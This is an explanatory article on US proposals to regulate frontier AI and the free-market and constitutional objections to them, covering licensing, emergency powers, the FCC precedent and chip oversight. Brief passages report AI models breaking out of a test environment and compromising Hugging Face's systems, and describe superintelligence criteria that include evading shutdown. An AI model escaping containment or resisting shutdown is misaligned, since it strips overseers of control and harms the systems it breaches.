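# Free-market and constitutional objections to federal regulation of frontier AI, and the replies to them

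## What powers over frontier AI have been proposed for the federal government?

In the United States, frontier AI regulation means rules for the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Since 2024, members of Congress and advocacy groups have drafted bills that would let federal officials test these systems, hold back their release or shut them down. Free-market groups reply that such powers would slow innovation, shelter the largest firms from competition and give officials too much discretion. Other critics, many of them lawyers, argue that some of the powers go beyond what existing statutes or the Constitution allow. The proposals range from requiring a company to publish a safety plan to, in at least one case, letting the government take away its model. Either objection may be stronger against some of these powers than against others.

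### Frontier models and the compute threshold

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model produces useful text, code or images. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so several bills treat the theft of weights, or even their possession, as a national security matter.

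"Most capable" does not work as a legal definition because its meaning changes every few months and a developer cannot be sure before training what a model will be able to do. Drafters instead use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy for capability. Developers budget for compute in advance, outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran, and more compute has generally produced more capable models. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

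The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a U.S. Senate bill that uses this threshold of 10^26 operations, would also require owners to report any data center with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Running at that maximum, such a center would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days. Real training runs would take longer because they fall well short of the theoretical maximum. Very few organizations own a data center this large. Much of the threshold's appeal is that it leaves out universities, most start-ups and nearly every business that merely uses AI.

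A compute threshold is still only a proxy for how dangerous a model is. Better training methods yield the same abilities with less compute, so a fixed threshold will eventually miss dangerous models, and as chips get cheaper it will also cover ordinary ones. Some drafters would avoid this problem by regulating uses, such as a hiring tool or a medical device, regardless of the underlying model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the two approaches, using California's SB 1047 of 2024 as its example of regulating models and Texas's HB 1709 as its example of regulating uses, and proposed regulating the company as a whole instead. Use-based rules suit harms that depend on context, but they are poorly suited to preventing the theft of a model's weights or damage a model does inside the developer's own network before it has any customers.

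### How a federal power reaches a company

Federal power over a private company normally starts with a statute, passed by Congress and signed by the president, that names an agency and defines its powers. The agency fills in the details by rule, usually after publishing a draft and taking public comments, which can take a year or more. A rule binds everyone it covers, but the agency can also issue an order that binds a particular company and can take effect the same day. A company can challenge either in federal court, where a judge will consider whether the statute gave the agency this power, whether the agency followed the required procedure and gave adequate reasons, and whether the Constitution allows the action.

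The government can act most quickly by issuing orders. Lawfare describes an example from export control, where the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter that imposes a license requirement immediately, without public comment. The bureau has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The company can contest the letter afterwards but must comply in the meantime.

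*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a legal memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, considers whether the executive branch could build a licensing system for AI from existing laws. The most promising candidates include the Defense Production Act, the export control statutes and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The memorandum concludes that full licensing would almost certainly need new legislation, which is why bills have been proposed.

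### The powers in order of severity

Disclosure is the least demanding requirement for a company. The developer must publish how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks and then follow what it published, but it still makes every decision about the model. Lawmakers agree on disclosure more than on the other proposals. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, and counts California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the examples.

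Incident reporting adds a duty to tell officials when something has gone wrong. The incidents listed in Senator Maria Cantwell's 2026 policy framework include loss of control over autonomous agents and failures of critical safeguards, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending proposals by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

An audit gives an outsider access to the company's records. Some audits check only whether the company followed its own published plan, so a company with a weak plan can pass. More demanding audits check whether the plan is good enough. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of 2026, includes both kinds. As the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) summarizes it, the bill would require an annual compliance audit for large developers and, for very large ones, a review by a licensed private body of whether their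 safeguards are adequate.

The proposals described so far let a company train and release what it likes so long as it reports and submits to checks. A licensing rule would instead make the company wait for an official's approval, so a slow or understaffed agency would have the same effect as one that refuses. A veto is milder because the company gives notice and may proceed unless the agency objects within a fixed period. Critics and supporters tend to call both powers "licensing", which confuses the argument, since agency delay harms a company far more under a licensing rule than under a veto.

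The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency suspension in the face of "an imminent catastrophic risk". Such a suspension can apply to an existing model, which may already have millions of users, and the official who issues it will often have to act on incomplete evidence.

The most extreme of the proposed powers are seizure and destruction. An agency can lift a model's suspension and, in principle, return seized weights, but it cannot return chips it has destroyed. A company that loses its only copy of a model's weights also loses whatever it spent on training. Critics of AI regulation bring up these powers most readily, so it is important to be exact about which proposals include them.

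### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

The most sweeping text is a model bill by the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group. A model bill is a draft that members of Congress may borrow from, and it has no legal force. The group first posted the text in March 2024 and formally launched it on April 9. Its web page for the bill, *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), links it to one part of an action plan by the consultancy Gladstone AI, whose staff had consulted more than 45 government offices, non-profits and AI labs. The details below follow the section-by-section account in *RTFB*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi).

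The bill would create an agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by a presidential appointee confirmed by the Senate. The agency would sort AI systems into four tiers of concern.

The bill initially classes AI systems as *low concern* if their final training run used fewer than 10^24 operations, and it places no restrictions on them.

*Medium-concern* systems are those at or above 10^24 operations that do not meet the test for a higher tier. The developer must register a training plan in advance, including the maximum compute, purpose and location, and then test the system every month. If the system scores 80 percent on any listed benchmark, the developer must report the result and stop training, because the system now counts as high-concern.

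*High-concern* systems, which need permits, include those with at least one capability that could pose a major security risk and those whose capabilities are at or very near the frontier. The second criterion would cover a leading company's next flagship system whether or not anyone had shown it to be dangerous.

The bill leaves the definition of the "extremely high concern" tier to the agency, which would have 12 months to write it and 30 months to set the conditions for deployment. The agency would have to consider, among other things, whether there are mathematical proofs that a system is robustly aligned (roughly, that it will reliably do what its makers intend) and whether the system is inherently unable to help anyone build weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz doubted that any system in this tier could pass, so he read the tier as a ban in practice.

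Under the bill, a high-concern system would need four separate permits. The hardware permit covers one collection of chips, and a substantial addition to it requires a new application. The training permit covers one system with the features the developer declared beforehand. A third permit, to hold the resulting weights, covers only that set of weights. The deployment permit covers the final version of the model and a specified group of users, and the developer must apply again if either changes substantially. Specialized tools for tasks such as fraud detection and weather forecasting would qualify for a fast-track form of less than two pages, and systems that already exist would be exempt.

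Panels of three randomly chosen officials would score each application within 60 days. Rejected applicants could appeal to a board and then to the courts. The panels would consider the applicant's plans for insurance and incident reporting, as well as its "resources, abilities, reputation". Mowshowitz favored most of the bill but objected to this part because a company that met every written requirement would still not be entitled to a permit. He thought an administration could use that discretion against Elon Musk or against newcomers in general.

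The penalties include 10 to 25 years in prison for anyone who defied an emergency order, trained a system after the agency had refused a permit, knowingly broke a permit's conditions or knowingly lied in an application. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit would be a misdemeanor, punishable by six months to a year. Mowshowitz noticed that this creates an odd incentive, because a developer who never applies risks a shorter sentence than one who applies, is refused and goes ahead anyway.

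Then there are the emergency powers. The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. During the emergency, by Mowshowitz's account, the government could:

- confiscate a model's weights
- freeze permits that the agency had already granted
- order a developer to halt particular work on frontier AI, or to add safeguards
- restrict the use of computing hardware
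- halt the whole field with a moratorium
- take "any other actions consistent with this statutory scheme" that the agency's head thinks necessary against an imminent major security risk

The list does not include destroying hardware. Only the last item could be read to allow it, and general words at the end of a list of specific powers are a weak basis for such a drastic power. The bill would also speed up the agency's rulemaking and limit how courts may review it.

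Free-market critics objected immediately, on both of the grounds set out at the start. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an unconstitutional system of prior restraint, meaning a government act that forbids speech before it takes place. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for lighter rules on new technology, called it the most authoritarian piece of tech legislation he had read in his career.

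The Center published a new version a year later, and some of the changes look like responses to that reception. The Responsible AI Act of 2025, as the Center for AI Policy (2025) announced it, exempts systems with narrow applications and any developer that spends less than $1 billion on training. Its reach is very different from that of the 2024 bill, whose first threshold was 10^24 operations. Independent auditors also have a more central role. In the 2024 bill, an outside audit was one of several precautions the agency might require. Under the new version, a developer would need an auditor's certificate that its safeguards against catastrophe were adequate. A federal office, now called the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit and could demand further safeguards before granting a deployment permit, the only kind of permit the announcement mentions. The new version keeps emergency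 powers and adds compensation for innocent parties, but the announcement does not list those powers, so it does not establish whether the 2024 seizure clause remains.

### The Senate's review office: S. 5616

Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* on December 19, 2024, with the Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, the Republican Jerry Moran and the independent Angus King as co-sponsors. The bill died when that Congress ended a couple of weeks later, but it shows how far a bipartisan group of senators with an interest in national security was prepared to go in regulating frontier AI.

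The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, with an authorized budget of $50 million. The office could impose tests and safety standards on developers only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, but it would also study unforeseen risks from advanced AI and report on them to Congress. The bill covers a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations, it is either general-purpose or designed for one of those fields, and users in the United States can access it. Read literally, the last condition may exclude a model that a company uses only internally.

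Before releasing such a model, the developer would run an evaluation designed by the office and submit the results with a written notice. The office could then open a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days. If it found that the developer had not sufficiently mitigated a national security risk, it could prohibit deployment but would have to explain why. The developer could request a second review, also limited to 90 days, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

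The bill would give the office a veto over releases but would not require developers to get a license. The office "may" review a model but does not have to, and the bill forbids outright only the release of models that the office has already prohibited. Developers would not have to wait for a review to finish, although the Secretary could set timelines by regulation. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison, and other violations would cost up to $1 million a day.

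The Act lacks several powers that the Center's bill includes. It does not require a permit for training or grant any power to halt a training run, though developers would have to follow federal standards for adversarial testing and cybersecurity while they trained. It also provides no emergency powers, no authority to seize weights or destroy hardware, and no way for the office to recall a model once the developer has lawfully released it. Instead of requiring an independent audit, the Act has the office assess the developer's own test results. The office may also ask for further materials and set up ways to verify cybersecurity measures. The chip and data center provisions only cover information, requiring owners to report where their largest facilities are and sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing to check the identity of foreign customers.

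### Testing in the Energy Department: S. 2938

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would create a testing program in the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers and already do classified weapons work. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part, and could not deploy their models unless they did. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, which was the maximum fine in the Romney bill.

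*Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a trade-press report from Biometric Update, describes the arrangement as pre-market approval and predicts that industry and civil-liberties advocates will object to placing it inside an energy agency. It also identifies a gap in the bill, which would have the department update Congress every year but includes no standing system for reporting incidents.

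A developer would have to give the department its code, training data and model weights on request. The company would keep its own copy and its ownership, and the government would use the weights to test the model, so this would not be a seizure. The bill gives no power to confiscate weights or destroy equipment. Whether the government could keep its copy secure is a fair but separate question. The program would also facilitate independent third-party assessments and blind evaluations of models where feasible.

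The bill goes further than its predecessors by requiring the department's program to develop options for Congress on preventing or managing superintelligence, and it names nationalization as a possibility. Senator Marsha Blackburn's nearly 300-page discussion draft of March 2026 contains a similar instruction. *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, strongly objects to that instruction. Both proposals call only for studying nationalization, and Congress would have to pass another law to carry it out.

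### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in both chambers in September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until the government had set up a federal agency to protect the public from AI risks. Companies would have to stop training during the pause, whereas the Romney bill would let them continue while they argued with the office.

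The definition of superintelligence is based on what a system can do. The criteria include the ability to accelerate AI research and development, to get into secured digital or physical systems without authorization, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. Some existing models appear to meet the second criterion. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model broke out of a test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The ban might therefore cover existing systems if meeting one or two criteria is enough, but it might cover nothing for years if a system must meet them all.

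The provisions that Crowell & Moring report do not include audits, seizure of weights or destruction of hardware. The ban and the pause are severe even without those powers. But a ban on release restricts what a company may do with its property, which is legally different from the government taking it.

Of these texts, only the 2024 model bill expressly lists the seizure of model weights, and it limits that power to a declared emergency. None expressly provides for the destruction of hardware. The AI Kill Switch Act, a newer House bill, would require a company that received a shutdown order to preserve the model's weights. Both versions of the Center's bill include independent audits, as an option in 2024 and as a requirement in 2025. Under S. 5616, government officials review the developer's own test results, while S. 2938 would have the Energy Department facilitate third-party assessments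 where feasible.

### The position in December 2026

None of these proposals is law. Congress had passed no comprehensive statute on AI development by mid-2026, as the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* noted, and it still had not by early December. The binding rules for frontier developers come from the states. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that wants federal standards, counted three state statutes on safety frameworks in August. An executive order of June 2026 led to a "voluntary framework" for developers, which the administration reportedly finished in early August but did not publish, according to the Center for American Progress. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the administration has in practice been holding back frontier releases based on criteria it has not specified. If so, the country already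 has a form of pre-release control that no statute defines.

Most of the many pending bills would give the government less power than the texts above. The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, had 11 bipartisan co-sponsors by mid-November. It combines disclosure, incident reports and audits with a power to issue emergency orders, but does not require developers to get approval for each model. Several members of Congress would go further. Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the Sanders-Casar bill, reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement (AI systems building more capable AI systems) until federal guardrails are in place, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorized systems.

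The midterm elections of November 3 changed who decides which of these bills get a hearing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. AI was part of the reason. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Democrats will chair the committees and hold subpoena power from January, and incoming chairs have already promised to investigate AI companies.

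Passing a statute would be harder, because 56 senators are four short of the 60 needed to end debate on an ordinary bill. President Trump can also veto legislation, and neither majority is large enough to override him without Republican votes. Bills that have not passed lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, so S. 2938, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the FRONTIER Act will all have to be reintroduced.

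Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would displace only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes. Trahan may go ahead without him, although the bill needs Republican votes in the Senate.

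The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has joined safety advocates in supporting stronger powers. Its roadmap, published after the election, calls for mandatory incident reporting, liability rules and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

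## Would a federal AI regulator concentrate too much power?

Free-market critics argue that an official with the power to halt a dangerous model could also halt the model of a company that had annoyed the president. They predict that officials who control permits will reward friends and punish critics, that enforcing the permits will require wide surveillance of computing, that emergency powers will outlast the emergency, and that an agency in charge of AI will gain a say over most of the economy as AI enters every product. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks policymakers may be trading the hypothetical danger of very powerful AI for the real danger of authoritarian control of computing and science.

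### The incentives of officials

The theory behind the first step is public choice, a branch of economics that James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock helped found in the 1960s. It assumes that people in government, even honest ones, look after their careers, budgets and allies much as people in business look after profits. An official who approves an AI product that later causes trouble will be blamed, as Law & Liberty's *AI's Future* points out, while one who rejects a safe and useful product will face little criticism, because people don't miss a product they never had. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* makes the same point and adds that bureaucracies benefit from "stability, scope, and control".

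These incentives push officials toward caution. If officials can choose which developers to be cautious with, they can also play favorites, and that discretion is hard to remove from AI regulation. According to Law & Liberty, a detailed safety code would soon be out of date, but a standard vague enough to last would give regulators "enormous discretion". Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports strong regulation, describes much the same dilemma on thezvi. Clever lawyers can get around any set of technical rules, so rules that ignored a developer's attitude would have to be much stricter for everyone. Letting officials use their judgment avoids the need for stricter rules but risks favoring insiders.

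Mowshowitz thought the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill left too much to judgment. It did not fix a passing score for applications, so a company could spend a fortune preparing to train a system without knowing what would get it approved. He wanted clear safety and security requirements instead. He saw some advantage in considering an applicant's reputation, but he thought the bill as written put too much trust in the officials who would judge it. Under the bill, senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. These rules guard against capture by companies but not against pressure from the president, who would appoint the agency's head.

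The Cato Institute worries most about political pressure. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) predicts that an agency vetting models would punish politically disfavored companies, and he thinks the risk is especially high because AI produces speech. Will Duffield, also of Cato, had already criticized the 2024 bill as a prior restraint on speech.

### What happened with broadcast licenses

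Broadcasting is the obvious precedent. A television or radio station needs a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which decides whether the station serves the "public interest", a term that can mean almost anything.

Officials of both parties have exploited this. Newton Minow, President Kennedy's FCC chairman, threatened to take away television stations' licenses, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Brendan Carr's attack on TV stations echoes JFK's FCC chairman*. Richard Nixon's White House never formally banned critical journalism, but according to the history site Brewminate, it recognized that stations had reason to be careful because they depended on license renewal. In *FCC: The Ups and Downs of Radio TV Regulation*, Ray (1990), who headed the commission's complaints and compliance division for seventeen years, found that its licensing and disciplinary decisions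 were "whipped by political winds" under both Republicans and Democrats.

The latest case is still in court. On April 28, 2026, the FCC ordered Disney's ABC to apply early to renew its eight stations' licenses, which were due for renewal between 2028 and 2031. Such orders are extremely rare and almost never involve network-owned stations, according to TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* (2026). The commission said it was investigating whether Disney had broken anti-discrimination rules. But President Trump had repeatedly urged the FCC to strip ABC of its licenses, and five days before the order the ABC host Jimmy Kimmel had made a joke about the first lady.

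Brendan Carr, the FCC chairman, denied any connection with the joke. Some evidence supports him. The investigation began in March 2025, and the Los Angeles Times' *As Kimmel mocks Trump, ABC's TV station licenses are under review* (2026) reports that Carr told the paper an action on ABC was coming before the first lady called for Kimmel's firing.

Judge Loren AliKhan nevertheless found that ABC would probably show retaliation. On November 25 she blocked the review while the lawsuit continues (CBS News, *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses*) and denied the FCC's request to dismiss the case (Lindsay, 2026, *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order*). She cited at least 11 times that Trump had publicly urged the FCC to take the licenses away. Her order is preliminary, and the FCC says it expects to win. The order is also narrow, because she declined to forbid other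 formal or informal threats against the network.

ABC still has its licenses. Legal experts told the Los Angeles Times that the bar for denying a license is high and that a challenge would take years. But the review itself put pressure on the company by making it defend its licenses years ahead of schedule. The FCC's leverage also extends beyond broadcasting rules. TV Tech reports that companies including Verizon, Paramount, Nexstar, Charter and AT&T agreed to drop diversity efforts to get their mergers approved.

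Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, saw a different failure. His *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024) describes how broadcasters gradually wore down the duties of fairness, competition and diversity that came with their licenses, until the system mainly protected the companies that held them. The same license can lead to both this problem and political bullying. It is valuable because others cannot have it, so the holder will lobby to keep rivals out and will also hesitate to offend whoever can revoke it.

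### Would AI licensing go the same way?

In some respects an AI license would give officials more leverage than a broadcast license does. A station renews every eight years, but a frontier developer may release several models in one year, and under the 2024 bill each would need its own permits. A developer refused a permit would also have to keep its model off the market while it sued, whereas ABC has stayed on the air while it fights the FCC. AliKhan's injunction came almost seven months after the FCC's order. A frontier model can lose much of its commercial value in that time, so even a developer sure to win in court might prefer to give the government what it wanted.

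Other differences favor AI licensing. Two stations cannot broadcast on the same frequency in the same place, so the FCC sometimes had to choose between rivals. AI models do not interfere with one another in this way, so an agency could license every developer that qualified. An AI license could also depend on a narrower test than whether a station serves the public interest, which specialists have no way to measure. One such test is whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, which they can measure imperfectly. The comparison with broadcasting is therefore stronger against a bill that lets officials weigh a company's reputation than against one that lists the tests a model has to pass.

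Congress and the courts would have to hold the agency to those tests, and the 2024 bill would have made that harder. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute's main objection was to the bill's rulemaking section, which he read as an attempt to get around Congress and the courts. Mowshowitz partly agreed. He accepted a clause that let the agency skip the usual 60-day wait before a new rule takes effect, because Congress could still overturn the rule. He rejected another clause that would have let the agency reissue a rule Congress had struck down after changing one important threshold or consequence by 20 percent.

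Mowshowitz was uneasy about the limits on judges, but less opposed to them. If the agency made a definition or a scoring criterion stricter, a court could set the change aside only on "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so would pose no major security risk or that the agency had exceeded its authority. A company would find it very hard to prove the absence of a major security risk, since it would be arguing about systems that may not exist yet. Mowshowitz thought judges had enough room to decide whether the agency had exceeded its authority. That depends on how broadly Congress writes the authority, and this bill told courts to interpret it broadly.

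### Finding the chips and finding the models

Thierer argues that stopping developers from training frontier systems without a permit would require "Orwellian" levels of surveillance. The remark appeared in TIME magazine, and R Street Institute's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reprints it. He also doubts that China would follow the same rules.

The amount of surveillance depends on what officials would have to find. The blogger Scott Alexander responds to the surveillance objection in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which defends Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project for joint American and Chinese control of AI chips. Plan A goes much further than most bills in Congress. Chip factories, their customers and data centers would register with the government and accept inspections. Data centers that train AI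 would have to show that they were running the code they claimed, and the chips would eventually carry software that let either government stop them.

Alexander compares this to the rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections, doctors and patients put up with paperwork and occasional shortages, and nobody calls the result a police state. He guesses that the burden on the chip industry would rise from about average among American industries to around the 95th percentile. Ordinary computers would be exempt, at least at first. A leading AI chip costs about $40,000, and Plan A estimates that training one frontier model without such chips would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers.

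This answer is good on locating chips but less convincing on finding out what they are doing. A Xanax pill has few uses, but a data center full of AI chips can forecast the weather, process hospital records or train a prohibited model. To tell these apart, an inspector needs to see some of the customers' work or have a reliable way to check it without seeing it.

Models that people can download are even harder to police. Wheeler expects "pirate AI" to spread like pirate radio. The FCC finds unlicensed stations by tracing their radio signals, but a copied model gives off no such signal, so a rule against possessing its weights could lead officials to search private computers. Plan A avoids this by stopping companies from training new open-weight models after 2030 and leaving existing copies alone. Alexander concedes that the ban is a real loss of freedom.

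Thierer's objection is therefore weak against rules for chip factories and the largest data centers, but it would be stronger if training became cheap enough to do elsewhere. Jules Robins, who read the 2024 bill at Mowshowitz's request, worried that developers might already be able to train frontier models without many specialized chips. Mowshowitz expected such methods to remain inefficient for some time. Astral Codex Ten puts the largest successful decentralized training run so far at about 0.1 percent of frontier scale.

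### Emergency powers

Emergency powers do tend to last. In his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*, the economist Robert Higgs described a ratchet in which government grows during a war or depression and shrinks only partway back afterwards. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades, which the law let them do without a vote in Congress.

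The 2024 bill has a stronger check, since only Congress could extend an AI emergency beyond a year. A rule against declaring a new emergency the day after the old one lapses would be worth adding. Mowshowitz dislikes emergency powers and expects governments to invent emergencies to use them, but he defends having some. He asks what else a president should do after deciding that an AI system is an imminent threat to national security, since waiting for Congress to pass a law would take too long. He believes presidents already have this power in practice and would rather see it written down, with elections as the democratic check.

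Elections are a weak check on any single order because the next election may be years away and few voters will base their vote on how the government treated one company. The argument for setting out the government's power in written rules is better, and events in 2026 have strengthened it. An executive order of June 2 disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models, but the Center for American Progress notes that the government put export controls on Anthropic's models ten days later. In Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, calls the White House's earlier intervention over one of those models "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

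Londoño, Cato's analyst, opposes a system like the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new drugs, but he thinks informal approval is in some ways worse. Developers do not know what standard they have to meet, the government need not publish its reasons, and there is no regular appeal. He wants Congress to create a process by statute that covers only significant risks and limits the regulator's power. A new statute would not by itself end informal control, though. Unless Congress also restricted the older powers, a president could use the new process against some companies and export controls against others.

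### A growing remit

In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), Thierer and Chilson argue that an agency with authority over every use of AI would regulate the whole economy and become a "shadow legislator" in place of Congress. They say Congress creates specialized agencies because those agencies know more than it does about a particular field. AI has a common technical core, but judging its risks in policing takes different knowledge from judging them in music, and existing agencies already have much of that knowledge.

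That is a serious objection to an agency for all of AI, but most bills on frontier models are narrower. The Romney bill's review office, limited to weapons and cyber risks, would have no authority over a hiring tool's fairness. Critics reply that narrow powers do not stay narrow. The James Madison Institute maintains that "government chokepoints expand if left unchecked", and in 2026 it applied this argument to a proposal to give security agencies first access to frontier models.

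Cable television is an example of a regulator's remit growing. In the 1960s the FCC extended its authority to cable under a 1934 statute that did not mention it, and the Supreme Court upheld the move in 1968. The FCC's rules then held cable back for years. This history is better evidence for critics than the account in The Daily Economy, which says cable ended the dominance of three big networks because it was outside the FCC's jurisdiction.

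The 2024 bill would have encouraged such growth. It required the agency to review its thresholds for high-concern systems every year and fix any that were inadequate, but not to relax those that had become needlessly strict. Mowshowitz wanted the review to work in both directions. Otherwise, as computing gets cheaper, the agency could end up regulating ordinary software firms without anyone having decided that it should.

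### Power in private hands

Private AI companies could also threaten liberty. Transformer argues that they should not decide alone how to deploy models that matter to national security. Alexander warns that, if nothing changes, one company could win the AI race and take over much of the work people are now paid to do. The state might then seize that company or merge with it, and either way the public would have little say. Private companies also already carry out some of the surveillance that critics fear. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to report a Canadian user to the police, months before that user killed eight people.

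Public choice theory gives no reason to trust executives more than officials, so this is a fair reply to anyone who assumes an unregulated market has no concentrated power. But licensing would not necessarily spread power out. The same few companies would keep their models, and an official would gain the power to stop them, but the official and the companies may find it easier to cooperate than to fight.

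Plan A tries to prevent this by making developers publish their research, so that other companies with enough computing power could build comparable systems. It forecasts that in 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Alexander is less optimistic, and points out that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban on open-weight models without the duty to publish research. Because the ban concentrates power, the country would then be worse off by Plan A's own standards.

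### Discretion over a single company

Officials can retaliate against a company when they have discretion over its case. Licensing with vague criteria gives them many chances to use that discretion, and merger reviews and export controls also give them some. Fixed thresholds leave fewer decisions to officials. From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* criticizes licensing but accepts that limits on hardware, measured in total operations, could apply fairly to every company. Requiring companies to publish a safety plan also leaves less room for retaliation, because officials have no permit to withhold.

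Thierer and Chilson apply the same objection to audits. They argue that there is no scientifically correct way to rank privacy, safety and accuracy, so audits of systems that produce or arrange speech could allow political meddling. They were writing about algorithms in general, though, and an auditor who checks whether a developer has protected its model weights against theft has far less room to impose political preferences than one who checks whether a chatbot is fair.

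Almost any AI agency, including one that issues no licenses, risks excessive caution, regulatory capture and a growing remit. Wheeler, writing for Brookings, rejects licenses but wants a new federal agency to enforce standards for the effects of all AI, regardless of the developer's size. Its officials could not withhold a permit, but they would have the economy-wide role that Thierer and Chilson fear. A licensing office for a handful of developers would have a smaller remit but more power over each company.

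If Congress chooses licensing, it can limit that hold. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) advises the government to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. A developer with a right to a permit once its model passes certain tests can ask a judge to enforce that right, which is much harder if officials may also consider reputation. The Romney bill falls between these two approaches. Its deadlines and its duty to give reasons would restrain the review office, but the office would decide whether a developer had done enough about a risk. Those limits also wouldn't stop the office from examining a critic's model but not a friend's.

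## Would federal rules slow AI innovation and protect the largest firms?

An agency that treated every company alike could still do harm by slowing them all down. Free-market critics predict that federal rules on frontier models would reduce the number of AI products and delay them, and that the leading companies would find the rules easiest to bear. Economists have measured both effects in other industries, and some of the measured effects are large. It is much less certain that a few AI developers, each spending billions of dollars a year, would react to rules the way app makers and medical-device start-ups have.

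### How rules hold back new products

A licensing rule costs developers money most directly by delaying releases. If an agency takes 90 days to approve a model that would earn $500 million a year, the developer loses or postpones about $123 million in revenue while it keeps paying staff and renting chips. Audits can also cause delay. In their R Street Institute essay, Thierer and Chilson note that developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so many audits would be obsolete before anyone finished them. They add that each required sign-off gives opponents of AI another chance to hold up a product.

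Much of the cost of compliance has little to do with a company's size. A small developer pays nearly as much as a large one to write a safety plan and hire an auditor. Investors also worry about whether the regulator will approve the product and on what terms, and they may wait to find out or put their money somewhere else.

The hardest loss from regulation to measure is the products that nobody builds. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) describes this loss with a simple model. A developer expects an app to earn revenue *r* and to cost *C* to build, and launches it if *r* is greater than *C*. If a new law adds *k* to the cost and takes *d* away from the revenue, the developer launches the app only if *r* − *d* is greater than *C* + *k*. Because *r* is a guess, equal to the true revenue plus a random error, some of the apps that developers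 abandon would have been hits. If developers could predict revenue perfectly, the public would lose only the least valuable apps.

### The case for permissionless innovation

"Permissionless innovation" is the principle that people may build and release new technology without asking the government first. In Thierer's version, as summarized in the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. The strict form of the precautionary principle instead requires developers to show that a product is safe before releasing it.

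In 2024 Thierer cited the internet's history to a House subcommittee as evidence that heavy regulation slows innovation. In the 1990s Congress and the Clinton administration made freedom to innovate the default for the internet, while Europe chose heavier mandates. By his count, 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American, and it is hard to name any that are European. He wants Congress to regulate what AI systems do rather than how companies build them, and to stop treating new services as "guilty until proven innocent". He also thinks the United States needs a strong technology industry to compete with China.

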